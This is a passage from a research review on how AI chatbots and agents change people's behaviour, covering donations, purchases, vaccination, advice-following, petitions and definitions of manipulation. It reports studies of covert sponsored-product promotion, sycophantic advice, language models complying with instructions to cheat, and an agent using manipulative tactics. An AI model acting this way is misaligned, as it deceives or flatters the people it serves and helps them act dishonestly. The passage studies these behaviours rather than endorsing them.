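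A survey can rank messages correctly and still exaggerate their effects. Tappin and Hewitt use an estimate of the cost of pandemic advertising that assumes six people get vaccinated for every ten who come round to vaccination in a survey. Other research they cite puts the number between 3.3 and 5.5.

### Paid attention and easy actions

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues point to two limits on their results. The first is that they paid participants, recruited through Prolific, about £12 an hour, and talking to the chatbot was part of the job. Outside a study, most people would have to choose to start such a conversation and stay in it. The UK AI Security Institute says it is unclear how far people will do so voluntarily.

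The number of people who agree to talk to the chatbot could matter more than the choice of strategy. Tappin (2025) argues in the essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that a message's effect on a population depends on how many people see it as well as how much it moves each of them. Suppose a charity offers the petition chatbot to 1,000 people and 2 per cent accept. If it works as well on those 20 people as it did in Study 2, the charity gains about four signatures. Switching from facts about the issue to the best strategy would add one or two more, whereas doubling the number of people who accept would add four. The people who accept may also differ from paid participants. If they are mostly keen supporters, they may be easier to mobilise, but some would have signed anyway.

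An AI that people already use every day would not need to recruit them, but it would still need an occasion to raise the subject. The eight-week experiment on basic income had trouble with this.

The second limit is that the actions required little effort or sacrifice. Signing took a name, an email address and a few clicks, and any money people gave came from a small bonus or from the researchers. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues call for research on actions with higher stakes, such as vaccination, changes of diet and choices about which news to follow. The attitude-minus-cost model gives a reason to expect smaller effects on such actions. A conversation that adds one unit of log-odds would raise signing from 20 to about 40 per cent, but it would raise an action that only 2 per cent of people take to about 5 per cent. Practical help, which these experiments held constant, might also start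 to matter for harder actions, because there would be more obstacles for it to remove.

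## Donations, purchases and health as tests of AI influence

Besides petition signing, which takes a minute and costs no money, researchers have tested whether AI can get people to donate money, choose a particular product, book a vaccination or exercise more. The AI in these experiments supplied arguments, plans, practical help or requests, often several at once. Researchers measured both beliefs and behaviour in only some of the experiments.

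### Giving part of a bonus to charity

For their study of donations, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues chose Save the Children as the charity because it suited the human canvassers. The 18 canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked by text, typically for about ten minutes, with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. Each of the 2,888 participants then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity.

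Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The share of people who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and donors in the AI group gave 12.9 pence more on average. Random assignment doesn't fully rule out bias in that last comparison, because the AI and the canvassers may have led different kinds of people to give.

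Practical help cannot explain the AI's lead, since everyone had the same simple choice about the same bonus. A request alone can't explain it either, because canvassers also ask for money as their job. If people gave mainly because someone asked, the two groups should have given about the same. If the canvassers' requests worked as well as the AI's, and their arguments didn't reduce donations, asking accounts for at most 6.6 of the AI's 21.3 pence.

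The belief explanation fits better. The researchers told the model to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve, which could change a person's mind about whether a few pence are worth giving, even if they already approved of the charity. But this was the only strategy the researchers gave it, so the study can't show that these facts worked better than anything else the AI might have written. The AI can also write far more in ten minutes than a person can.

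About four and a half months later, the researchers gave returning participants another £1 and the same choice, without a conversation. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on these donations. The cost and request explanations predict this result, but it could also occur if participants' beliefs had changed and the change had faded. If the AI's lead over the canvassers had shrunk to 14 per cent of its original size, as the AI's effect on policy opinions did, about 2 pence would remain. The estimated lead of 1.4 pence (95 per cent interval −2.2 to 5.0) is consistent with that.

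### Why people's own accounts are weak evidence

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also tried to find out how the AI had raised the money. Participants rated their conversation partner on 14 statements about seven possible mechanisms, including emotion, commitment, if-then plans and facts about impact. The AI scored higher than the canvassers on all 14. Its biggest lead was on if-then plans (15.0 points), followed by commitment (12.6). Facts about impact, which the AI had instructions to use, came third (10.3).

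The AI probably did not raise money mainly by helping people plan, although these ratings suggest it did. The chance to give came in the same session, which left almost nothing to plan. The scores are more likely high because people who found the conversation convincing agreed with any favourable description of it. The researchers warn that the ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced.

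The scores are also differences between the AI and the canvassers. An experienced canvasser probably tells people what their money will do, but has little reason to ask when and where they will donate a bonus that is already on offer. So planning could show the biggest gap because the canvassers rarely did it, even if it didn't affect donations.

Ratings like these can show how people experienced a conversation, but researchers have to vary the strategies at random to learn what caused the donations. They did this in the second petition study, where planning worked about as well as asking for commitments.

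### Advice without a persuasive goal

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, found that an AI can seem very convincing without having any effect. They entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize each would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some participants first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some decided alone. In total, 572 people took part, including the human advisers. The researchers gave the model a description of the decision and told it to stay on topic, but did not tell it to favour giving or keeping the money.

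Participants rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, by more than 0.9 standard deviations on each measure. Yet people who consulted the AI gave £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice, though all these differences in donations could be due to chance.

The study was large enough to detect an effect like the one on gifts to Save the Children. That effect was a rise of 21.3 per cent of the money at stake, which would be about £21 here. The 95 per cent interval for the AI's effect compared with no advice, calculated from the published test result, is about −£10 to +£1.

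The transcripts suggest that the advice had so little effect because the AI mostly went along with people. It endorsed what the person was already inclined to do in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for human advisers, and it never openly challenged anyone. When it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. When the researchers put the decision to the model directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts, but in conversation its suggestions moved towards what the user had in mind.

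An adviser that agrees with everyone could even reduce giving, by making people less uncomfortable about keeping the money. Maier and colleagues note that people readily find justifications for choices that benefit themselves, and that a language model could supply more. The AI group gave the least, but the difference is too uncertain to count as evidence.

A persuasive goal can lead the model to keep arguing for a donation when someone says they would rather keep the money, and a direct request makes the person agree or refuse. The neutral adviser had no instructions to argue for giving or to ask for a donation. This may explain why the two studies had such different results, but they also differed in the charity, the model and the stakes. Maier and colleagues also had people state a planned amount before they took advice, which may have made them less willing to change it.

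An AI can influence behaviour without a persuasive goal if its advice consistently leans one way. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment covering more than 10,000 visits to a large public hospital in China, in which patients were randomly offered a chatbot to consult before their appointments. The chatbot attached warnings to about nine in ten mentions of antibiotics and traditional Chinese medicine, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this to developers' efforts to avoid legal liability.

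Offering patients the chatbot reduced the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87 per cent, and increased the share with a test by 2.7 points, from 23 per cent. Only 17 per cent of the patients who received the offer used the chatbot. If the offer affected only those patients, the changes among them were about 27 and 16 points.

These results fit the belief explanation, since patients who had read warnings about drugs may have been less keen to take them. But doctors write the prescriptions, and the chatbot may also have made it easier for patients to question a doctor or ask for a test. Either explanation would account for the effects being concentrated among doctors who described themselves as open to patients' input. The same patients kept having slightly more tests in the following months, which is easier to explain by a lasting belief than by help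 with a single appointment, though Chen and colleagues regard that follow-up as only suggestive.

### Choosing a sponsored book

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. They varied how participants shopped and, of the books that came up, marked a random fifth as sponsored, so someone choosing blindly would pick a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time.

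| How people shopped | Share who chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books listed first | 22.4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% |

Putting a book first had little effect. It is a weak form of practical help because it makes the book only slightly easier to choose. Telling the chatbot to promote the sponsored books added 34 percentage points. This didn't make the books any easier to choose, so the difference came from what the chatbot wrote about them.

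Much of the promoting chatbot's influence seems to have come from how it described the alternatives. On average, it wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one. The best predictors that someone would choose a sponsored book were warnings about the other books and flat descriptions of them. These are correlations, because the experiment didn't control when the models used each tactic. Only 22 per cent of the people who used this chatbot reported noticing any bias, which is another reason to distrust people's accounts of what influenced them.

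Salvi and colleagues tested whether participants wanted the books they had chosen by offering each of them $1 instead. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept the book, with no detectable difference between the groups. The researchers conclude that the chatbot created real conviction, since people talked into an unwanted book should have taken the dollar. But about two-thirds of people took it, although the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, so most cared little about their choice whether or not the AI had promoted it. With about 400 people in each group, the study could also have missed a difference of several percentage points. When participants learned which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 points in the groups where a chatbot had promoted the sponsored books and by 1.2 points in the search group, where the change could be due to chance.

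The experiment favours the explanation that AI persuaders change minds, at least about which book is best. It doesn't show that AI can get people to buy something they had not planned to buy, because everyone had already agreed to pick a book.

In *Whale You Go Green?*, Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026) found what looks like the opposite result, that choices changed while attitudes changed little. They had 576 Americans choose between four pairs of products, such as two shampoos with different amounts of packaging, before and after the intervention. People who talked aloud with an animated character (a beluga whale, Greta Thunberg, Emma Watson or an unnamed woman) made between 0.4 and 0.6 more low-packaging choices than people who had no conversation. A typed chat using the same facts had no effect. General environmental attitudes rose detectably only among people who talked with the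 whale, and willingness to donate to a climate cause did not change in any group.

However, nobody in this experiment bought or received a product. Clicking on the picture with less packaging, minutes after a conversation about packaging, may be more like giving the expected answer in a survey than like shopping.

### Vaccine chatbots that argued and one that also helped with booking

The human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine prevents most cervical cancers, but many parents delay it or have doubts about it. *Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a chatbot could persuade 930 hesitant parents in the United States, Canada and Britain. Some parents spent at least three minutes with one of two chatbots that argued for the vaccine, some spent the same time reading official health information, and some received nothing.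 At the start, the parents rated their likelihood of vaccinating their child at an average of 28 out of 100.

The chatbots raised this figure by 7 to 10 points compared with no message, but did no better than the official text. Parents who used them were no more likely to click through to book a pharmacy appointment or to report, 15 and 45 days later, that their child had been vaccinated. ReachMD's summary of the published trial, *LLM Chatbot Conversations and Parental HPV Vaccine Intentions in a Trial* (2026), gives a final sample of 1,297 parents. The more conversational chatbot's effect on intentions was still detectable after 15 days but not after 45, and again no group reported more vaccinations.

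This is evidence that changing an intention may not change behaviour, but it is weaker than it looks. In the experiments that Webb and Sheeran pooled, the effect on behaviour was a little over half the effect on intention. At that rate, the chatbots' initial effects on intention of 0.30 and 0.44 standard deviations would have led to effects on behaviour of only about 0.16 and 0.24. The intentions also faded before many parents could have acted on them. After the conversation, the average parent was still more likely than not to leave the child unvaccinated.

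Researchers often report only people's intentions. *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025) describes a trial with 915 American adults who had never completed screening for bowel cancer. A chatbot and a single AI-written message each raised their intention to take a stool test by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 7.5 for material written by experts. It is not known whether the messages led more people to take the test.

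*A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found a change in behaviour. In a randomly chosen half of 180 school classes in Shanghai and Anhui province, parents of girls could use a chatbot for two weeks. It answered questions about the vaccine's safety and benefits, as well as its cost, where to get it and how to make an appointment. Every four days, coordinators sent these parents the link again. The other parents received only the usual local promotion of the vaccine.

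Within two weeks, 7.1 per cent of parents in the chatbot group had booked or obtained a vaccination for their daughter, compared with 1.8 per cent of the other parents. This is a rise of 1.4 in log-odds, at least as large as the effect of the petition conversations. The rise is only about 5 percentage points because so few parents would have acted without the chatbot.

Parents' willingness to vaccinate fell slightly in both groups, to 71 per cent with the chatbot and 68 per cent without it, even though the researchers counted every parent who had booked as strongly willing. Confidence in the vaccine did not differ detectably between the groups. Parents who had the chatbot learned more, scoring 7.1 out of 10 on a knowledge test, compared with 6.2 for those without it.

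About seven in ten parents were therefore already willing to vaccinate, and the chatbot seems to have helped some of them act. This favours the explanations that the chatbot made acting easier or that it prompted parents to act, but the trial can't distinguish between the two. The booking information may have mattered most, or the reminders, which Hou and colleagues acknowledge may have kept the vaccine in parents' minds. Changed beliefs may also have played a part, since nearly nine in ten users asked about safety and side effects, and a reassuring answer could have settled a willing parent's last doubt. The chatbot also led many more parents to consult a health professional (49 per cent, compared with 18), who may have done some of the persuading.

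Few children were vaccinated, with official records showing 17 vaccinations in the chatbot group and one in the other group. The difference is probably not due to chance, but the numbers are too small to estimate the size of the effect. The rest of the outcome consists of appointments reported by parents, who knew whether they had been given the chatbot. Appointments are still worth counting because the most popular version of the vaccine was scarce, and parents often had to wait six months or longer for it.

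The two vaccine trials gave almost opposite results. Hesitant parents who heard arguments became more willing to vaccinate for a while but did not act. In the other trial, mostly willing parents who also had booking information and reminders acted more often without becoming more willing. We would expect this pattern if AI mainly makes it easier to act on existing views. But the trials also differed in country, length and price, and the three-minute conversations had much less time to have an effect.

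### Exercise coaching and better plans

*Bloom* (Jörke, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI coach in an exercise app that already helped people plan. For four weeks in 2025, 54 people used the app, which had weekly plans, reminders and a picture of a garden that grew as they completed their workouts. In one version, a chatbot called Beebo also discussed their goals, wrote and adjusted their plans, and encouraged them. In the other, which had no language model, people made their own plans from a menu.

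People with the coach reported larger changes in their beliefs. On a five-point scale, their belief that their current activity was good for their health rose by 1.2 points, compared with 0.8 in the other group. The researchers did not test whether this difference could be due to chance, because they had collected many survey measures without firm predictions.

Both groups walked about 1,680 more steps a day than in the three months before the study. Everyone had the app, so there was no group without it for comparison, and some of the increase could be due to the season or to people volunteering when they were ready to exercise more. The coach did not seem to increase steps further. The group with the coach gained 692 fewer steps a day than the group without it, with an approximate 95 per cent interval from 1,540 fewer to 155 more. A large benefit over those four weeks looks unlikely, but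 the study was too small to detect a modest one. Activity declined less from week to week with the coach, though this too could be chance.

The belief that changed may also be a poor motive for doing more. Someone who learns that digging the garden counts as exercise can feel better about how active she was that week without exercising more. The coach also made plans easy to change, which helped some people keep going when it rained or they were tired. But that flexibility could also make it easier to do less, and one participant felt that the AI was "talking me out of doing the work."

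The trial doesn't show whether AI-written plans help, because both groups had plans. But a chatbot can get people to write better ones. In *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (Schimpf, Christoforakos and colleagues, 2026), 543 people in Britain set a personal goal and made an if-then plan for it. Coders scored the plans from 0 to 4. The average was 0.85 when a chatbot had only explained the principles, and 3.29 when an AI had pointed out what was missing, for example by asking for a definite moment to replace "this evening".

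The better plans came with weaker stated intentions to act. Intention was 5.87 with the simplest chatbot and 5.22 with the one that had every feature, about half a standard deviation lower. This may be because it is easier to intend something vague than to promise a particular action at a particular time. The plans may still have worked, since earlier research found that plans can work without strengthening people's intentions, but Schimpf and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone carried out their plan.

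### Decisions people were about to make anyway

| Experiment | What the AI supplied | Beliefs or intentions | Behaviour | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, donations | Facts about impact, persuasion to give | Only indirect evidence | Gifts rose by 21.3 pence in the pound | Belief |
| Maier and colleagues, donations | Advice that mostly agreed with the user | Rated very convincing | No detectable change | None |
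| Chen and colleagues, hospital visits | Warnings about drugs, support for tests | Only indirect evidence | Fewer prescriptions, more tests | Belief, or easier to question a doctor |
| Salvi and colleagues, books | Promotion of some books over others | Only indirect evidence | Sponsored choices more than doubled | Belief |
| Sehgal and colleagues, HPV vaccine | Arguments | Intentions rose, then faded | No detectable change | Counts somewhat against belief |
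| Hou and colleagues, HPV vaccine | Facts, booking information, reminders | Knowledge rose, willingness did not | More bookings and vaccinations | Cost or request |
| Jörke and colleagues, exercise | Coaching and help with plans | Beliefs seemed to rise more | No detectable difference | Too small to tell |

The AI's writing seems to have changed behaviour most when people were going to make a decision anyway. The donors had a bonus to divide, the readers had a book to choose and the hospital patients had an appointment. They could act on a changed belief with almost no extra effort. Vaccinating a child or exercising more takes effort on another day, and the arguments and coaching had no detectable effect on either behaviour. The one chatbot that got more people to arrange a vaccination came with booking information and regular reminders.

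Seven experiments that differ in so many ways can't establish this pattern, but it is what the attitude-minus-cost model predicts.

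## When AI writes the plan, the words or the form

In most conversations with a chatbot, people bring a problem and ask for help, and nobody has told the chatbot to persuade them. The University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice* summarises an Anthropic report on what people ask Claude, the company's chatbot. Of the conversations seeking personal guidance, 27 per cent concerned health, 26 per cent work, 12 per cent relationships and 11 per cent money. Some users said they asked Claude because they could not afford professional help.

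Suppose a landlord has kept a tenant's deposit, and the tenant asks a chatbot what to do. The chatbot could tell her about her options, or it could also do some of the work. An AI agent, which can operate websites and other software by itself, could do nearly all of it.

| What the AI supplies | In the tenant's case | Cost that falls | What she still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A suggestion | A free service settles disputes over deposits | Finding out what is possible | Plan, write and send |
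| A plan | Find the photos tonight, write to the landlord tomorrow, file a claim if he hasn't replied in two weeks | Planning and remembering | Write and send |
| Ready-made text | A finished letter | Time, skill and the discomfort of confronting someone | Check and send |
| An agent's action | The agent files the claim | Nearly all the remaining effort | Approve it or stop it |

The tenant already wanted her deposit back, so most of this help makes it easier for her to act. But the suggestion also leads her to believe she now has a way to get it.

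If someone lets an AI agent file a claim unless she objects, the agent files it even when she does nothing. The gap in organ donation between opt-in and opt-out countries shows how much changing the default can matter.

People who ask for help are often close to acting already, and some would have acted without it. This makes the effect of AI in ordinary use hard to measure.

### How often people follow the advice

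In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice.

So did 59.5 per cent of the control group, who had received suggestions about hobbies from the chatbot. The 16-point difference doesn't measure the effect of advice on behaviour, because the two groups were reporting on different actions. Someone the chatbot advised to walk more may have been planning to anyway, and the study had no group with the same problems that received no advice. Luettgau and colleagues also acknowledge that participants may have misremembered what they did or given the answer they thought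 was expected.

The researchers varied the chatbot's instructions at random, which allows a better test. Telling it to give actionable advice made no reliable difference to how many people followed the advice. This is only weak evidence against the idea that AI works by making action easier, because the instruction only slightly increased the number of practical suggestions, perhaps because GPT-4o makes plenty of them anyway. Giving the model personal information about the user raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent. Advice that suits a person's circumstances may be easier to carry out, more convincing, or both.

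If the attitude-minus-cost model is right, people should follow demanding advice less often. Luettgau and colleagues used AI models to score how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming the advice was, and found no relation between the combined score and whether people followed it. Even when the advice was high-stakes, more than 60 per cent said they had followed it. However, participants helped steer the conversations, so someone who is ready to change jobs is more likely to get advice about doing so.

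People can also think highly of advice that changes little. In the lottery experiment by Maier and colleagues, participants found the AI very convincing. Yet among everyone who took advice from the AI or a person, the amount they had in mind beforehand accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in what they finally gave.

In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of advice without relying on people's accounts of it. They asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven investment products. Each employee then saw one of two AI recommendations, chosen at random, and could revise the portfolio. One was much riskier, only because two versions of GPT-4 had given different answers to the same question.

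The difference between the two groups' final portfolios was 37 per cent of the difference between the recommendations they saw (95 per cent interval 30 to 43). It would have been 100 per cent if everyone had copied their recommendation. About four in five people revised their portfolios, and those who did typically moved about halfway towards the AI's version.

Saving effort explains little of this, because participants had to enter their final choices afresh, with their earlier portfolio and the AI's side by side, so keeping the old one was about as easy as copying the new one. Argument also explains little. Among the half of participants who also saw a short explanation of the recommendation, 41 per cent of the difference carried over into their portfolios, compared with 32 per cent among those who saw only the numbers, and that gap could be due to chance.

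People may have taken the numbers as evidence of what a sensible portfolio looks like, which would mean their beliefs changed without an argument. Or they may have felt they were supposed to respond, because they had just seen a recommendation and been invited to choose again. Little was at stake, since the pension was hypothetical and the bonus that depended on it was at most 30,000 won (roughly $20).

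### Messages that people send word for word

Having an AI write a difficult message spares the user the effort, and some of the discomfort, of finding the words. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where such help had gone wrong. The Anthropic-led team used AI models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from about a week in December 2025.

Sharma and colleagues looked for action distortion, among other things. A conversation has the potential for it when a user largely hands over to the AI an action that involves their values, such as ending a relationship. The distortion becomes actual if the user then acts in a way that doesn't fit those values. They give the example of a person who cares about a forest but has no time to oppose a plan to clear it, so she asks an AI to write a public comment. If the comment misstates her position, her action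 doesn't express her beliefs and values, even though they haven't changed.

Complete scripts were the most common form. In one group of conversations about dating, Claude wrote message after message over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, specifying which emojis to use and how many hours to wait before replying. Users appeared to send these messages with few or no changes, then came back to ask what to say next. Some people who had sent Claude's messages to partners or relatives later told it they regretted doing so, typically with remarks such as "It wasn't me."

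Whether or not this is manipulation, users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for distortion.

Sharma and colleagues found signs of actual distorted action in 0.018 per cent of conversations, or about one in 5,600. They found signs of actual distorted belief, such as acting on a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed, in 0.048 per cent, or about one in 2,100.

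These figures don't show that AI distorts beliefs more often than actions. The researchers analysed 13,172 conversations with a moderate or severe potential for distorted action, but only 7,200 with the same potential for distorted belief. Actual distortion of belief is probably easier to detect, because a user can accept a false claim and describe acting on it in the same conversation. Distorted action can usually be detected only if the user returns and expresses regret.

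Sharma and colleagues regard both rates as likely lower bounds, mainly because people who regret a message have little reason to tell the chatbot that wrote it, and others never realise that what they sent didn't match their values. The researchers' first filter also missed about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. But classifiers also flag some harmless conversations by mistake. If that happened to one harmless conversation in 10,000, it would account for more than half of the rate for actions.

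The rates also do not show what caused anyone to act. A man who sends a break-up message written by Claude might otherwise have written his own that evening, and regretted that too. The study also counts only actions that seem to have gone against the user's values. If the tenant sends a letter that Claude wrote and is glad she did, neither rate includes her, even if she would not have sent one without Claude's help. The rates are therefore almost no guide to how often AI makes it easier for people to do what they want.

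Transcripts often end before the person acts. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations*, examined 67 cases in which people asked a chatbot for help buying something, mostly accommodation or travel. The chatbot suggested options or places to buy in 52 of them. The user wrote more about the purchase in only 18, and nobody reported buying anything or deciding to.

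By contrast, in a survey that Tannenbaum cites, 57.5 per cent of American AI users said they had bought something on a chatbot's recommendation. The two findings are compatible, because the survey asked whether this had ever happened. If each conversation has a probability *q* of leading to a purchase, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *m* conversations does so is:

1 − (1 − *q*)^*m*

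If each conversation in which AI gives advice has a 2 per cent chance of leading to a purchase, someone who has had 40 of them has a 55 per cent chance of having bought something. A survey of how many people have ever bought something on AI's advice can therefore make AI seem very influential even if its advice rarely leads to a purchase.

### Easier lawsuits and easier petitions

If the difficulty of writing stops people from acting, they should act more when AI can write for them. The American courts provide some evidence that they do. People can bring a civil case without a lawyer, but they have to draft the legal documents themselves. *The New Pro Se* (2026) reports that the share of federal civil cases filed by people without lawyers rose from 11.3 per cent before generative AI became widespread to 16.9 per cent afterwards. The number of these cases rose from about 4,150 to 6,420 a quarter,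 while the number filed by people with lawyers fell slightly.

*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) shows how unusual this was. Excluding prisoners' petitions, the share of cases with a self-represented party stayed between 9.5 and 12.1 per cent from 2005 to 2022. The later increase was largest in the types of lawsuit that need the most drafting, which fits the idea that AI made it easier. But these court statistics do not show who used AI, and a chatbot may also have convinced some people that they had a case. More filings also do not necessarily mean that more of these people won.

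An AI tool on the petition website Change.org had a different result. The tool, added in 2023, turns a short description of a cause into a full petition. People in the United States, Britain and Canada got full access ten weeks before people in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) compared how petitions changed in the first three countries with how they changed in Australia. Trends had been similar beforehand, so any difference that then appeared was probably due to the tool.

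| What was measured | Estimated effect of access to the tool |
|---|---|
| Median length | 55 words longer, from about 110 |
| Reading level | 1.5 school grades higher |
| Similarity between petitions | 9% higher |
| Share that received a comment within 30 days | 1.1 percentage points lower (could be chance) |
| Share that reached ten signatures | 4.7 percentage points lower |

People who rated a sample of the petitions scored those written with access to the tool 0.86 standard deviations higher for persuasiveness. Yet a smaller share of petitions reached ten signatures. Among people who wrote one petition before the tool arrived and another afterwards, 30 per cent of the first petitions received a comment, compared with 25 per cent of the second, so an influx of weaker writers does not seem to be the reason.

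The number of people writing petitions did not rise detectably either, although writing one had become easier. This evidence is weaker because the researchers could compare the number only with a forecast based on earlier trends. Corpus and colleagues suggest that people may start a petition only when they are already determined to write one. If so, the effort of writing had been stopping few people from starting one.

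Corpus and colleagues offer three possible reasons why the petitions did no better. The tool may have improved the prose but not the substance, since it cannot supply local knowledge. Petition titles also became less specific. Readers may have distrusted text that sounded AI-written, though the site gave no hint that it might be. Or people may have felt less attached to petitions they had barely written, and so promoted them less.

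The last reason could matter a lot, because petitions get most of their signatures through social media, news coverage and links sent to friends. If the effort of writing a petition makes its author more committed to promoting it, a tool that removes that effort could weaken the campaign. But the study did not measure how much authors promoted their petitions, so this is conjecture.

A legal complaint is much harder to write than a 110-word petition, which may be why lawsuits increased after AI arrived but petitions did not. The Change.org study is the stronger evidence, however, because it has a comparison group. It shows that one step can become easier without more people acting or their actions becoming more effective.

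### Getting a machine to cheat

Some actions are hard because they feel wrong. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether handing a task to a machine makes cheating easier. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could make more money by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others had a simple computer program report for them.

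| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| By telling the program what number to report for each roll | about 75% |
| By choosing example data for the program to learn from | about 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

People cheated most when they did not have to state the lie themselves. The log-odds of cheating were about 4.7 higher when people set the dial than when they reported the rolls themselves, a slightly larger difference than that between opt-in and opt-out organ donation. Nobody argued for cheating or asked anyone to cheat, and the rewards for a given report were the same. This is strong evidence that reducing the moral discomfort of an action can change behaviour. Part of the effect might still come from belief, since people could infer from a "maximize profit" setting that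 the researchers find cheating acceptable. However, the results were similar when the researchers changed the labels.

The effect was much smaller when people wrote instructions in ordinary language, as they do with a chatbot. About 25 per cent asked for some cheating, and there was no evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked human assistants to. In a similar experiment on tax reporting, people told machines to declare 82.9 per cent of their income on average, and told human assistants to declare 85.0 per cent.

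The language models differed more from the human assistants in how often they complied with instructions to cheat. When told to cheat as much as possible, the human assistants complied about 25 to 40 per cent of the time, even though they lost money by refusing. The four models, all now old, complied in about 95 per cent of cases in the die task and 60 per cent in the tax task. Explicit instructions not to misreport reduced the models' compliance.

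A human assistant might therefore refuse to write a false refund claim that an AI would write. If a man who is not owed a refund can tell an AI agent to get his money back, he may never have to put the lie into words. But most participants who could give vague instructions in ordinary language did not use them to cheat, and 74 per cent said they would rather do the task themselves in future.

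## What counts as manipulation and what current evaluations record

A chatbot that writes a tenant's letter to her landlord influences what she does, but few people would call that manipulation. They might well if it frightened her into giving up her deposit. Regulators now prohibit some manipulation by AI, and developers test for it. A well-timed link or a completed form can also get people to act without lies or threats, and it is less obvious when such help becomes manipulation.

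### How philosophers define manipulation

Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which gives people reasons they can weigh, and with coercion, which leaves them only one sensible option. According to Joseph Raz, manipulation does not interfere with a person's options but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions".

*The Ethics of Manipulation*, Robert Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018, revised 2026), reviews attempts to define manipulation more precisely. Some writers say that manipulation bypasses reason, as subliminal advertising would if it worked as well as people fear. That definition leaves out guilt trips, which most people would call manipulative even though the target can think about them as much as she likes. A definition that counted every non-rational influence would be too broad, because it would include dressing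 smartly for an interview.

Other writers treat manipulation as trickery, in which the manipulator gets someone to hold a false belief, feel an emotion that doesn't suit the situation, or pay too much attention to something minor. This account fits Iago's treatment of Othello but not nagging, which doesn't deceive anyone.

Nagging fits better with the view that manipulation is pressure that falls short of coercion. For example, a doctor might pressure a patient to take a drug by making it clear that he will be upset if the patient refuses. A chatbot that makes it awkward to say no also applies this kind of pressure. A simple request need not, and Joel Feinberg places requests at the mildest end of a range that also includes manipulation and persuasion.

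Noggle's own theory, the Mistake Account, tries to cover both trickery and pressure. It holds that trickery leads people into a mistaken belief, emotion or focus of attention, and that pressure leads them to act against their own better judgement. The claim about pressure is open to doubt, because a parent who buys a phone to stop a child's nagging may have sensibly judged that the peace is worth the money.

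*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally exploits a weakness in how someone makes decisions, and that person is not aware of this and could not easily find out. Deception is one way to do this. Under this definition, an open guilt trip is only a failed attempt at manipulation, because a person who notices the influence can take it into account.

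If they are right, manipulation should be much less effective when people can see it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI agent tried to move people towards a negative belief. Their beliefs moved by 15.3 points out of 100 in ordinary conversations, but by only 3.3 when the interface pointed out the agent's manipulative tactics as they occurred. This supports the idea that people can resist manipulation they notice, although the warnings may also have made them distrust the agent's better arguments. But in the book-shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a warning and "Sponsored" labels made little difference.

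Nudges, which steer people by changing how choices are presented without taking any away, are harder to classify. Susser and colleagues don't consider nutrition labels manipulative, because they are in plain view and help people reflect. Putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria is plausibly manipulative, because it exploits a bias without people noticing, though the benefits may justify it. Practical help falls somewhere between these. A woman can see that a chatbot has filled in a form for her, but may not realise how much more likely this makes her to send it.

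Susser and colleagues object to manipulation mainly because they think it threatens people's autonomy, their ability to make their own decisions. A reply, *Autonomy and online manipulation*, argues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so researchers would have to test whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy.

### Actions that do not fit a person's values

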